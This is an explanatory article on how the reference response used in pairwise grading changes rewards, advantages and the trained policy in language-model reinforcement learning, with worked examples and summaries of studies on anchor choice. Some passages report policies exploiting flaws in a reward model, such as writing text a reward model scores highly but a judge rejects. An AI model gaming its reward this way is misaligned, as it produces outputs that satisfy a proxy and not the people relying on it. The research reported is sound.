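# How the choice of reference response changes pairwise rewards in language-model training

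## How a comparison becomes a reward

To fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, developers have it write several answers to a prompt, score them, and update the model's weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking the result. No program can check an essay or a travel plan that way, so developers often use a second language model, the grader. They can ask the grader to score each answer out of ten, or they can show it two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In the second method, the answer that the model's answer is compared with is called the reference response, or the anchor in many papers. The same answer can earn a high reward against one reference and a low reward against another.

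### One prompt through a training step

The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The training code samples a group of responses to one prompt from the policy, often eight or sixteen. For a group of four, the grader makes four comparisons, each between one sampled response and the same reference response. In each comparison, it reads the prompt and both responses and judges which response is better.

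The grader's judgement must then be converted into a number. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which the reward is the probability that the grader assigns to the token that names the sampled response as the better one. This method suits graders that answer immediately. The paper notes that when a grader writes out its reasoning first, these probabilities often collapse and make poor rewards. The usual alternative is a discrete verdict. In the training run described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the grader chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and the developers mapped the levels onto a scale from 0 to 1.

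Suppose the grader returns win probabilities of 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, converts each of these rewards into an advantage, a measure of how far the response lies above or below the rest of its group. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, give the formula, which they credit to Shao and colleagues (2024). For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G:

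A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The mean here is 0.595 and the standard deviation 0.231, so the advantages are −1.40, −0.41, +0.58 and +1.23. Every token of a response inherits that response's advantage, and the update maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A positive advantage pushes ρ up and a negative one pushes it down, and the clip removes the incentive to push much further than ε in one update. The last term penalises drift and has nothing to do with the grader.

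The advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the four rewards, so adding the same number to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. If the grader had returned only verdicts (loss, loss, win, win), with a loss scored 0 and a win scored 1, the advantages would be −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training would reinforce the best response no more than the second best. If all four had won, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Reflection AI's trainer discards such groups.

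The group mean also adjusts for how hard the reference is to beat, which older algorithms have to handle separately. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO, in which a second network, the value model, predicts the expected reward. That reward depends on the reference, which the policy never sees while it writes. Showing the reference to the value model gives it a different input from the policy's, but hiding the reference makes the prediction inaccurate. In GRPO, all the responses in a group are compared with the same reference, so their average reward already reflects its difficulty.

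### The Bradley-Terry model and its three jobs

To work out what a different reference would have done to those four rewards, one needs some account of how win probabilities depend on the two responses. The standard account is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response y a single hidden score s(y), and sets the probability that y beats a at

P(y beats a) = σ(s(y) − s(a)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

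The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Scores are in log-odds, so each 1-point increase in the gap between two scores multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

| Score gap s(y) − s(a) | Odds of winning | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

The win probability for a negative gap is one minus that for the positive gap of the same size, so a response one log-odds unit below the reference wins 27% of the time. The four responses in the example have gaps of −1, 0, 1 and 2 from their reference. The formula uses only gaps, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the win probabilities.

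Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's older model, which behaves much the same. The scores are scaled by the amount of noise, so the same two texts may be 4 points apart for a decisive grader and 1 point apart for an erratic one.

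Reflection AI had people rate responses on nine attributes, such as coverage, clarity and tone, and found one dominant quality factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. This gives some support to describing judgements with a single score, though it does not test whether win probabilities follow the sigmoid. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) argue that practice violates the model's central assumptions, including that preferences are never circular.

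The same formula does three jobs in this field, and conclusions about one of them do not automatically carry over.

One use of comparisons is to fit a scalar reward model. Annotators compare stored pairs of responses, and a network learns to give each response a number so that the difference between two numbers predicts the annotators' choice. Sun and colleagues point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, and the network has to rely on features of the text to score them. Once fitted, the model scores each response on its own, without a reference response.

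Leaderboards, by contrast, rank whole models, and each model is compared many times. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million human comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. That is enough data to estimate each model's score directly. Reflection AI runs a similar arena in-house, in which an automated judge compares each candidate model with six anchor models, from weak to strong, on 455 prompts. The developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results and report the scores in Elo, the chess scale, where a 400-point gap normally means tenfold odds. Their model Beam scored about 44 points above a competitor, GLM 5.2. That gap corresponds to 0.25 log-odds, or a win rate of 56%, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

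The remaining use of comparisons, and the one at issue in training, is to supply rewards live. The verdict or win probability is itself the reward, so there is no need to fit a score, and the Bradley-Terry model is only a hypothesis about how that reward would change with another reference. A leaderboard fit adjusts for the strength of the opponents, so that a win over a strong model counts for more, but a reward taken from one live comparison includes no such adjustment. Because of this difference, results from studies of reference choice, most of which concern leaderboards, may not apply to training.

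### Reference response, reference policy, answer key

Xu and colleagues train their policy to maximise, on average over prompts,

P(y beats y*) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and both y* and π_ref go by the name of reference. The first is a reference response, a piece of text that the grader reads. π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model, here the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy's distribution has moved from the frozen one, and β sets the price of moving. Raheja and Pochhi give the usual reasons for paying it: the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward, and it keeps responses diverse. Swapping y* for a better text lowers the rewards. Swapping π_ref leaves the comparisons alone and changes only the penalty.

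A frozen reference policy can also write reference responses, as it does in one of the methods of Wang and colleagues. Raheja and Pochhi use "reference-free" for methods that drop the frozen model, whereas Jia and colleagues use it for comparisons that need no outside text.

A reward can also be based on an answer key. For a mathematics problem, Jia and colleagues give +1 if the response is equivalent to the correct answer and −1 otherwise, so a response identical to the key earns the maximum. Xu and colleagues call their y* the "ground truth answer", which can be confusing because they use it as a rival. A response identical to y* earns exactly 0.5, and a better one earns more.

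### Where references come from

Some references are fixed texts, prepared before training. Xu and colleagues use the ground-truth answer that comes with each prompt. Reflection AI had several models write candidates for each prompt and kept the first, in a set order of priority, that passed checks for factual accuracy and for being up to date. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. Wang and colleagues use a small set of reference responses (anchors) from a frozen policy instead of a single one.

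Other references change as the policy changes. The simplest is the policy's greedy output, produced by taking the most probable token at every step. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates such a response as a "quality anchor" and samples the rest of the group with more randomness. Jia and colleagues pick one member of the group at random and compare the others with it. They also use the reward of +1 or −1 directly as the advantage instead of computing it with the GRPO formula.

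A round robin compares every response in the group with every other, instead of comparing each with a single reference. Each response's reward is its share of wins. *Think-RM* (2025) computes advantages directly from a table of how strongly the grader preferred each response to each other one, without first computing these rewards.

These choices reflect a disagreement about whether the reference should change during training. Jia and colleagues argue that a fixed reference becomes outdated as the policy improves, so they want the reference to improve with it. Wang and colleagues prefer a fixed reference because it keeps the standard of comparison the same while the policy changes.

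### Why developers compare at all, and what it costs

Scoring a response out of ten takes one grader call and no reference, so pairwise grading needs a justification. The main one is that single-response scores bunch together. Zhang and colleagues found that as a policy improves, its responses become more alike, and a grader that scores them one at a time places them all in a narrow range, say 0.8 to 0.9. When the grader scored the same responses repeatedly, its scores varied about as much between repetitions as between responses. GRPO then divides by the small standard deviation, which magnifies the noise. Reflection AI also reports that single-response scores within a group cover only about a quarter of the reward range.

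Xu and colleagues add that a grader comparing responses doesn't have to keep one absolute scale across very different prompts. This matters more under PPO, which they use, than under GRPO, which cancels any constant offset per prompt. Pairwise graders are not always more accurate than scalar reward models. Jia and colleagues trained a pairwise grader that picked the preferred text in 57.5% of a set of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for their scalar reward model, which was trained on far more data.

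The number of comparisons depends on the scheme. Comparing a group of G responses with one outside reference takes G comparisons, and using n outside references takes n times as many. A round robin takes G(G − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the group size. Tournaments fall in between. Zhang and colleagues use a seeded knockout, which first ranks the group against the greedy anchor and then runs elimination rounds. This takes 2G − 2 comparisons in all.

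| Scheme | Comparisons | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group member as reference | G − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| One outside reference | G | 8 | 16 |
| Seeded knockout | 2G − 2 | 14 | 30 |
| Eight outside references | 8G | 64 | 128 |
| Round robin | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |

*IRPM* (2026) estimates that an earlier knockout method needs roughly n log n comparisons for n responses. Wang and colleagues give O(m log m) for their own scheme, which compares every pair in a group of m responses, but the count is quadratic, as they say in the next sentence. They present comparing each response with a handful of anchors as the more efficient option. With eight anchors, which they recommend as sufficient, this takes fewer comparisons than a round robin only for groups of more than seventeen responses.

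These differences affect training time. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports that comparing all pairs took 28 grader calls per prompt and 88.6 hours of training, while a tournament took 21 calls and 67.8 hours. Repeated voting, in which the grader judges the same pair several times and the majority decides, multiplies every figure in the table.

### Position bias

The most common remedy for position bias does too. Position bias is a grader's tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of quality. Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders and found that it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Their own grader, after initial fine-tuning, tended to favour the second.

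This bias can seriously distort rewards within a group. Suppose two responses are exactly as good as the reference, and the grader favours whichever text comes first by 60 to 40. If the training code shuffles the order, one response may earn 0.6 and the other 0.4, and GRPO will treat the gap as a difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, have the grader judge each pair in both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of calls. Xu and colleagues average the two results, so a response identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5.

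Reflection AI uses less compute by fixing the order for each prompt, so that the sampled response comes first for the whole group or second for the whole group. According to the report, position bias then cancels within the group. This is true of the ranking, since the bias affects every sampled response equally, but the rewards still shift. If position gives one of two equally good responses a 60 to 40 advantage, that advantage is worth about 0.4 log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding 0.4 to the score of every sampled response has the same effect on the win probabilities as making the reference 0.4 weaker.

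## What a fixed reference changes even when the Bradley-Terry model holds

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a weaker reference raises every win probability in a group and a stronger reference lowers them all, but neither changes their order. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so if response y scores higher than response z, y also has the higher chance of beating any given reference. One could therefore argue that every reference should produce the same trained model, because training makes higher-ranked responses more likely and the ranking doesn't depend on the reference.

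Sun and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, that a learned reward only has to be an increasing function of the true one. Such a function may change the preference probabilities, they write, but it "won't affect optimization results". Switching references also transforms the reward by an increasing function.

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, changing the reference doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt, but it can change which policy has the highest average reward. Training maximises this average over all prompts and all the responses a policy might write. The average depends on the size of each reward, which changes with the reference.

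### Steady and variable policies

Suppose policy S always writes a response with a score of 1. Policy V attempts something more ambitious, which scores 3 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, with equal chance. Both policies have an average score of 1, but their win rates depend on the reference:

| Score of the reference | Win rate of S | Win rate of V |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
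| 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Against the reference at −1, for example, V wins 98% of the time when it succeeds and 50% of the time when it fails, which averages to 74%. Responses scoring 3, 1 and −1 rank in that order under all three references, but which policy ranks higher depends on the reference.

The reason is the curvature of the sigmoid. Above the reference, the curve flattens towards 1, so a success gains V little over S and a failure costs it a lot. Below the reference, the curve flattens towards 0, so a failure costs little and a success gains a lot. A weak reference therefore rewards consistency, and a strong one rewards variance. For a policy whose scores have a small variance v around an average gap g from the reference, the win rate is approximately

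σ(g) + ½·v·σ″(g), where σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ)

The term with v is negative when the policy is better than the reference on average and positive when the policy is worse. Its magnitude is largest at a gap of about 1.3 in either direction, where the policy wins 79% or 21% of its comparisons.

This effect can outweigh a difference in average quality. A steady policy would need a score of only 0.05 to match V against the weak reference, but 1.95 to match it against the strong one. A developer who used the strong reference would therefore prefer V to a steady policy that was 0.9 points better on average. The ranking depends on the reference only because V's policy cannot predict whether an ambitious attempt will succeed. If it could write the response that scores 3 every time, doing so would earn a higher reward against any reference.

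The same thing happens inside a GRPO group. Suppose a policy switches between the two styles, and a group of four contains two steady responses, both scoring 1, and two ambitious ones, scoring 3 and −1. With the reference at −1, each steady response gets an advantage of +0.38, while the ambitious ones get +0.93 and −1.69, an average of −0.38, so training pushes the policy towards the steady style. With the reference at 3, the steady responses get −0.38 each and the ambitious ones average +0.38, so training pushes the policy towards the ambitious style.

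Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 increases its win probability by 0.23 against a reference at 0, but by only 0.01 against a reference at −4. Because all prompts share the same weights, training without per-prompt rescaling favours changes that help on prompts where the reference is about as good as the policy.

### The drift penalty

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the size of rewards matter even when the policy can choose each response freely. Raheja and Pochhi give the exact policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

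π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response's reward is higher than another's by Δ, training multiplies the odds of writing the first rather than the second by exp(Δ/β).

If two responses have scores of 2 and 0, their win probabilities against a reference response with a score of 0 are 0.88 and 0.50. With β set to 0.1, that difference of 0.38 multiplies the policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one by about 45. Against a reference response with a score of −4, the win probabilities are 0.998 and 0.982, and the difference of 0.016 multiplies the odds by about 1.17. If the reference policy wrote the two responses equally often, the optimal policy would write the better one 98% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second.

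If this were the only prompt, a developer could compensate by lowering β to about 0.004. But β is normally the same for all prompts, while the strength of the reference varies from prompt to prompt. When the reference is very weak, the penalty dominates and the policy hardly changes.

With three or more responses, adjusting β doesn't undo the effect of changing the reference, even on a single prompt. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write responses that score 0, 2 and 4. With the reference response at 0, the optimal policy writes the best response 73% of the time and the middle one 27%. With it at 4, the optimal policy writes the best 97% of the time and the middle one 2%. Both references give the same ranking and the same difference in reward between the best and worst responses. But with the reference at 0, most of that difference is between the worst and middle responses,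 while with the reference at 4, most of it is between the middle and best. Changing β scales both gaps by the same factor, so no value of β makes the two policies equal.

A reward based on a whole distribution of references avoids the differences between prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses a reward equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response outscores. Without ties, this share is spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt, however far apart the underlying scores are, so a given β moves the policy equally far from the reference policy on every prompt. With ties, which occur in rewards such as test-case pass rates, the result is only approximate.

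### Log-odds rewards and group normalisation

Converting each win probability into log-odds removes the dependence on the reference altogether. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s(y) − s(a)

The reference's score s(a) is now the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Even without that step, it would have no effect on average because, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a constant that doesn't depend on the response drops out of the expected gradient. The score also cancels in the formula for the optimal policy, because it multiplies Z and every numerator by the same factor. With log-odds rewards, S and V tie against every reference.

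When the reward is a win probability, the reference's score is inside the sigmoid, so subtracting the mean cannot cancel it. The table shows the advantages for the group of four from the earlier example, whose scores relative to the original reference are −1, 0, 1 and 2 points.

| Reward | Reference | Standard deviation of rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 4 points weaker | 0.018 | −1.64, +0.04, +0.68, +0.92 |
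| Win probability | Original | 0.23 | −1.40, −0.41, +0.58, +1.23 |
| Win probability | 4 points stronger | 0.044 | −0.94, −0.68, −0.01, +1.63 |
| Log-odds | Any | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation corrects the scale of the rewards. With the weak reference, the rewards span a range one-thirteenth as wide as with the original reference, but the advantages are about as large. This largely solves the problem of prompts with badly matched references, at least if the win probabilities are exact, but the division also amplifies any noise in them.

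GRPO's normalization does not restore the relative spacing of the rewards. With the weak reference, most of the signal discourages the worst response and the other three get similar advantages, while with the strong reference most of the signal encourages the best response. Dividing by a positive number also cannot change a sign, so the preference between steady and ambitious styles still reverses under GRPO. Normalization fully corrects for the reference only when a group contains just two distinct rewards, because the advantages then depend only on how many responses earned each.

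When rewards are win-or-loss verdicts, dividing by their standard deviation is less effective, even at correcting their scale. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√ρ) on each prompt, where ρ is the policy's success rate. Suppose all of a policy's responses to a prompt are about equally good and win 98% of the time. A small improvement in their scores then raises the win rate about 13 times less than it would for a policy that wins half the time, and raises the arcsine objective about 3.6 times less. Division cannot remove this remaining difference because the standard deviation includes the randomness of the verdicts.

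Log-odds rewards can't be computed from a single verdict, because treating a win as certain makes the log-odds infinite. They also magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. If a grader's probability moves from 0.98 to 0.99, the log-odds rise by 0.7, as much as if it had moved from 0.50 to 0.67. A grader is unlikely to be that precise at the extremes. If the reward is the win probability itself, the same error changes it by only 0.01.

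### Where preserving the order is enough

Sun and colleagues name two settings for their claim, sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits. In best-of-n, the simplest form of the first, a developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the developer keeps the same response whichever reference is used. In a contextual bandit, a learner chooses one of several actions in each situation. If each action has a fixed reward, the best action stays the same under any increasing transformation of the rewards. If an action can turn out well or badly, as the ambitious style does, the order of the possible rewards is no longer enough to determine the best action.

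Raheja and Pochhi note that without a drift penalty, the optimal policy always writes the response with the highest reward. That response is the same for every reference, so in this limiting case the order of the rewards is enough for training a policy. Real training stops far short of this limit, and developers usually don't want to reach it because such a policy has no diversity.

With a drift penalty, transforming the reward can change the optimal policy as much as replacing the penalty would, even if the transformation preserves the order of all responses. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the forward KL divergence swaps the two policies. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives an increasing, convex function of the reward that, combined with the reverse penalty, gives the same optimal policy as the original reward combined with the forward penalty.

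The claim also fails when developers add up several rewards, even for best-of-n. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare a response that beats a helpfulness reference and a harmlessness reference 90% of the time each with one that beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The two responses have equal sums of log-odds, but the sum of log win probabilities is higher for the balanced response. With a penalty weight of 1, using the second sum as the reward multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by about 1.8.

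### Subtracting a reference reward

Three lines of work use a reference together with a scalar reward model. They take the difference between two of the model's scores and either use it directly or convert it to a win probability. The Bradley-Terry model therefore holds by construction, at least for the reward model's preferences. This makes the experiments a fair test of the mathematics above, but they don't show how a grader behaves when it reads two responses side by side.

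Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract the average score of a few reference responses from each response's reward. They sample the references before training from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning. They don't apply a sigmoid, so this is a log-odds reward. They trained Llama 7B with PPO and compared the result with ordinary PPO. On harmlessness prompts, judged by a combination of GPT-4 and humans, their model won 32.4% of comparisons and ordinary PPO won 14.7%, with the rest ties. On a safety dataset the margin was smaller, at 36.7% to 30.6%. More references seemed to help. On one dialogue dataset, the win rate against ordinary PPO, as judged by a separate reward model, rose from 49.2% with one reference per prompt to 54.4% with five.

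A better objective can't explain these gains, because subtracting the same number from the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Shen and colleagues suggest several benefits, including less weight on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. Another is lower variance, which fits the mathematics and makes PPO's updates less noisy. But they also multiply the difference by a running factor to restore the scale of the original reward, which has the same effect as weakening the drift penalty. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the rescaling.

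Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the logarithm of the win probability, log σ(r − r_ref), as the reward. They define a response as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The optimal policy multiplies the original policy by an exponential of the reward, so if the aim is to reweight each response by its probability of being good, the reward should be the logarithm of that probability. This reward rises almost linearly with r below the reference and is nearly flat above it. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, a log-odds reward multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by about 10, while the log-probability reward multiplies them by only about 1.01.

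For the pair of responses with scores of 2 and 0 and β at 0.1, the three kinds of reward multiply the odds by very different factors:

| Reward | Reference at −4 | Reference at 0 | Reference at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 1.17 | 45 | 1.17 |
| Log of win probability | 1.17 | 288 | 410 million |
| Log-odds | 490 million | 490 million | 490 million |

The factors are in the millions only because β is far too small for that reward, and a developer would raise it. The important comparison is across each row, from left to right. When the reward is the log of the win probability, a weak reference still removes the signal, but a strong one doesn't. The logarithm also stops the choice of reference from affecting which of S and V is favoured. The log-sigmoid curves downwards everywhere, so it favours the steadier of two policies with the same average score.

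Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this reward with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". They trained with several penalty weights to compare models that had drifted equally far from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance, under both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. It also produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards, and fewer that used known tricks, such as formatting answers as lists.

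The ablations agree with the theory. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected when the score is a constant. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 did worse than using the raw reward. A Bradley-Terry reward model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt, so a score of 0 may be a very weak reference on one prompt and a very strong one on another.

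In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the win probability itself, σ(r − r_ref), as the reward, averaged over one or more references from the starting model, and call this Preference As Reward (PAR). They argue that rewards should be bounded, because very large ones are hard for PPO's value model to predict, and that they should rise fast at first and then level off. Because the references come from the starting model, the gap r − r_ref is near zero when training begins, which is where the sigmoid is steepest.

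The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and retested the log-sigmoid reward. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained models with the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and the win rates were adjusted for response length. PAR won 70.8% of comparisons. Rescaling the raw reward by its running minimum and maximum, without a reference, won 67.0%, and the log-sigmoid reward won 47.6%. The raw reward won only 0.1%, as the model learned to write text that the reward model scored highly but DeepSeek-V3 rejected.

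These numbers probably overstate the advantage of PAR's shape. Fu and colleagues used the same small penalty coefficient, 0.005, throughout this experiment, and it restrains training much more when the reward stays between 0 and 1 than when it can grow without limit. In their separate test with the raw reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at equal drift, so the poor result for the log-sigmoid reward does not contradict theirs.

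Fu and colleagues also found that training with one reference per prompt worked about as well as training with ten. Leaving the reference out, so that the reward was just σ(r), worked much worse. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, which resembles a much stronger reference combined with a more decisive grader. With this sigmoid, the policy learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model.

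They then compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models and several training algorithms. Under PPO, training on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with the raw reward but stayed stable with PAR. The differences were smaller under GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. The GRPO comparison is in effect between win probabilities and log-odds, because subtracting the group mean removes any reference score from the raw reward. On Llama3.1-8B, the final win rate was about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with the raw reward. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better, with a win rate of 0.84 against 0.81 for PAR.

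## References that are too strong or too weak

When the grader returns only wins and losses, a reference that is too weak or too strong can eliminate the training signal. If nearly every sampled response beats the reference, or nearly every one loses to it, the verdicts no longer separate good responses from bad ones, a state called saturation.

Suppose a policy wins a share p of its comparisons on some prompt. Two independently sampled responses then get different verdicts with chance 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.095 at p = 0.95. All the verdicts in a group of G responses are identical with chance

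p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a group of eight, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.95. The formulas hold even if the responses vary in quality, as long as sampling and grading are independent, but the score gaps in the table assume responses of equal quality.

| Win rate p | Score gap | Two verdicts differ | Eight identical | Sixteen identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
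| 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.095 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 92% | 85% |

The cost is the same for a reference that is too strong, since swapping p and 1 − p changes nothing in either formula.

Groups with nearly identical verdicts are also a problem. In a group with seven wins and one loss, each winner gets an advantage of +0.38 and the loser gets −2.65. At p = 0.95, about 83% of the groups with mixed verdicts have exactly one loss, so most of the remaining signal pushes the policy away from single responses that may have lost by chance.

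Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, the verdicts that still differ under saturation rank responses just as accurately. If two responses are 1 point apart and get different verdicts against the same reference, the better one is the winner 73% of the time, whatever the reference's score, because that score cancels out of the odds. Real graders probably do worse. If a grader picks at random in 4% of comparisons, the figure is 72% with a reference midway between the two responses, but 64% with a reference 3 points below the worse one. True losses to such a weak reference are rare, so random ones make up much of the total.

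Graders that return win probabilities don't produce exact ties, but their probabilities bunch near 0 or 1, as Reflection AI found with its grader's preference logits.

### Which prompts drive the update

Most of the learning therefore comes from prompts on which the reference is close to the policy in quality, even with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With groups of eight, a small difference in quality between responses has about four times as much expected effect on the update at a win rate of 0.5 as at 0.95, and 5.3 times as much without the division. If half the prompts are at 0.5 and half at 0.95, the half at 0.5 provides about four-fifths of the total effect with the division, even though both halves take the same compute to sample and grade.

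Training also changes which prompts are matched. A policy that starts level with a fixed reference and improves by 2.9 points moves from the top row of the table to the third, and two-thirds of its groups of eight no longer provide any training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) documents this process in group-based training evaluated on mathematics, where the rewards are not pairwise. By step 80, 443 more prompts had become saturated, while accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 22% to 33%. The paper constructs wrong responses for the solved prompts to remedy this. With pairwise rewards, a developer can also keep the prompt and replace the reference.

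### Twenty-two anchor models on a leaderboard

The most thorough measurements of the effect of reference strength come from research on model rankings. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval save money by comparing every model with a single anchor model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the ranking depends on the choice of anchor. Five open-weight graders compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 (500 difficult user queries and 250 creative-writing requests), for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each grader, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to all the pairs, then used each model in turn as the only anchor and checked how well the resulting ranking agreed with the full one.

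They measure agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a correlation of 0.957, and the worst was o3, the top-ranked model, with 0.818. Of the 231 pairs of models, 5 are in the wrong order when Gemma is the anchor and 21 when o3 is.

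The correlations form an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's rank, with low values for anchors at the top and bottom. The evidence is more consistent for top-ranked anchors. o3 was the worst anchor under all five graders, and its correlation fell to 0.662 with GPT-OSS 120B. Llama 4 Maverick, the study's example of a weak anchor, scored 0.827 with DeepSeek-V3 but 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B, which was above average for that grader. But in a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, the worst anchor was a weak one, Falcon 40B, at 0.600.

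Saturation explains the pattern. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the reference, all the other models lose on those prompts and a win-or-loss verdict can't distinguish between them. With Llama 4 Maverick as the reference, most models win on many prompts. With Gemma as the reference, the number of winning models per prompt is spread much more evenly.

These high correlations measure agreement with the same grader's full set of comparisons. Agreement with people is much weaker. Even DeepSeek-V3's full ranking has a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers.

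### Informativeness and its ceiling

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. An anchor's informativeness is the share of such cases across all prompts and pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3, informativeness ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini and explained about 59% of the variance in the anchors' correlations with the full ranking.

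The paper also gives an upper limit of 50%, which most of these values exceed. The limit applies to verdicts that record only who won. If a share q of the models beats the anchor on a prompt, about 2q(1 − q) of the pairs get different verdicts. This is the formula for two sampled responses again, and it peaks at 0.5 when half the models win. (With 21 opponents split 10 and 11, the exact figure is 52%.)

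The measured values are higher because the graders used five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, so a slight loss and a clear loss count as different. If all five verdicts were equally common, 80% of pairs would be informative. Even with only wins, ties and losses, all equally common, about two-thirds would be.

This also reconciles the paper's findings that o3 wastes two-thirds of the evaluation budget and that 45.5% of its samples are informative. If only wins, ties and losses counted, at most about 22% of the samples could be informative, all from the 250 or so prompts on which o3 didn't beat every response. Much of the rest must come from differences between slight and clear losses. The rankings ignore those differences because the researchers computed them after reducing the verdicts to wins, ties and losses. A model trained with all five levels as rewards, as Reflection AI's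 is, can still learn from a group in which every response loses.

### How many prompts, and how much the anchor matters

Uninformative prompts make a benchmark effectively smaller. To show that one model is better than another when it wins 55% of their informative prompts, a one-sided sign test needs 617 such prompts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Dividing by informativeness gives the total number required:

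| Share of informative prompts won | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best anchor | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to settle the closest comparisons under any of the 22 anchors. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference, reduces the number of prompts needed somewhat. In a simulation with average informativeness, it needed 930, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

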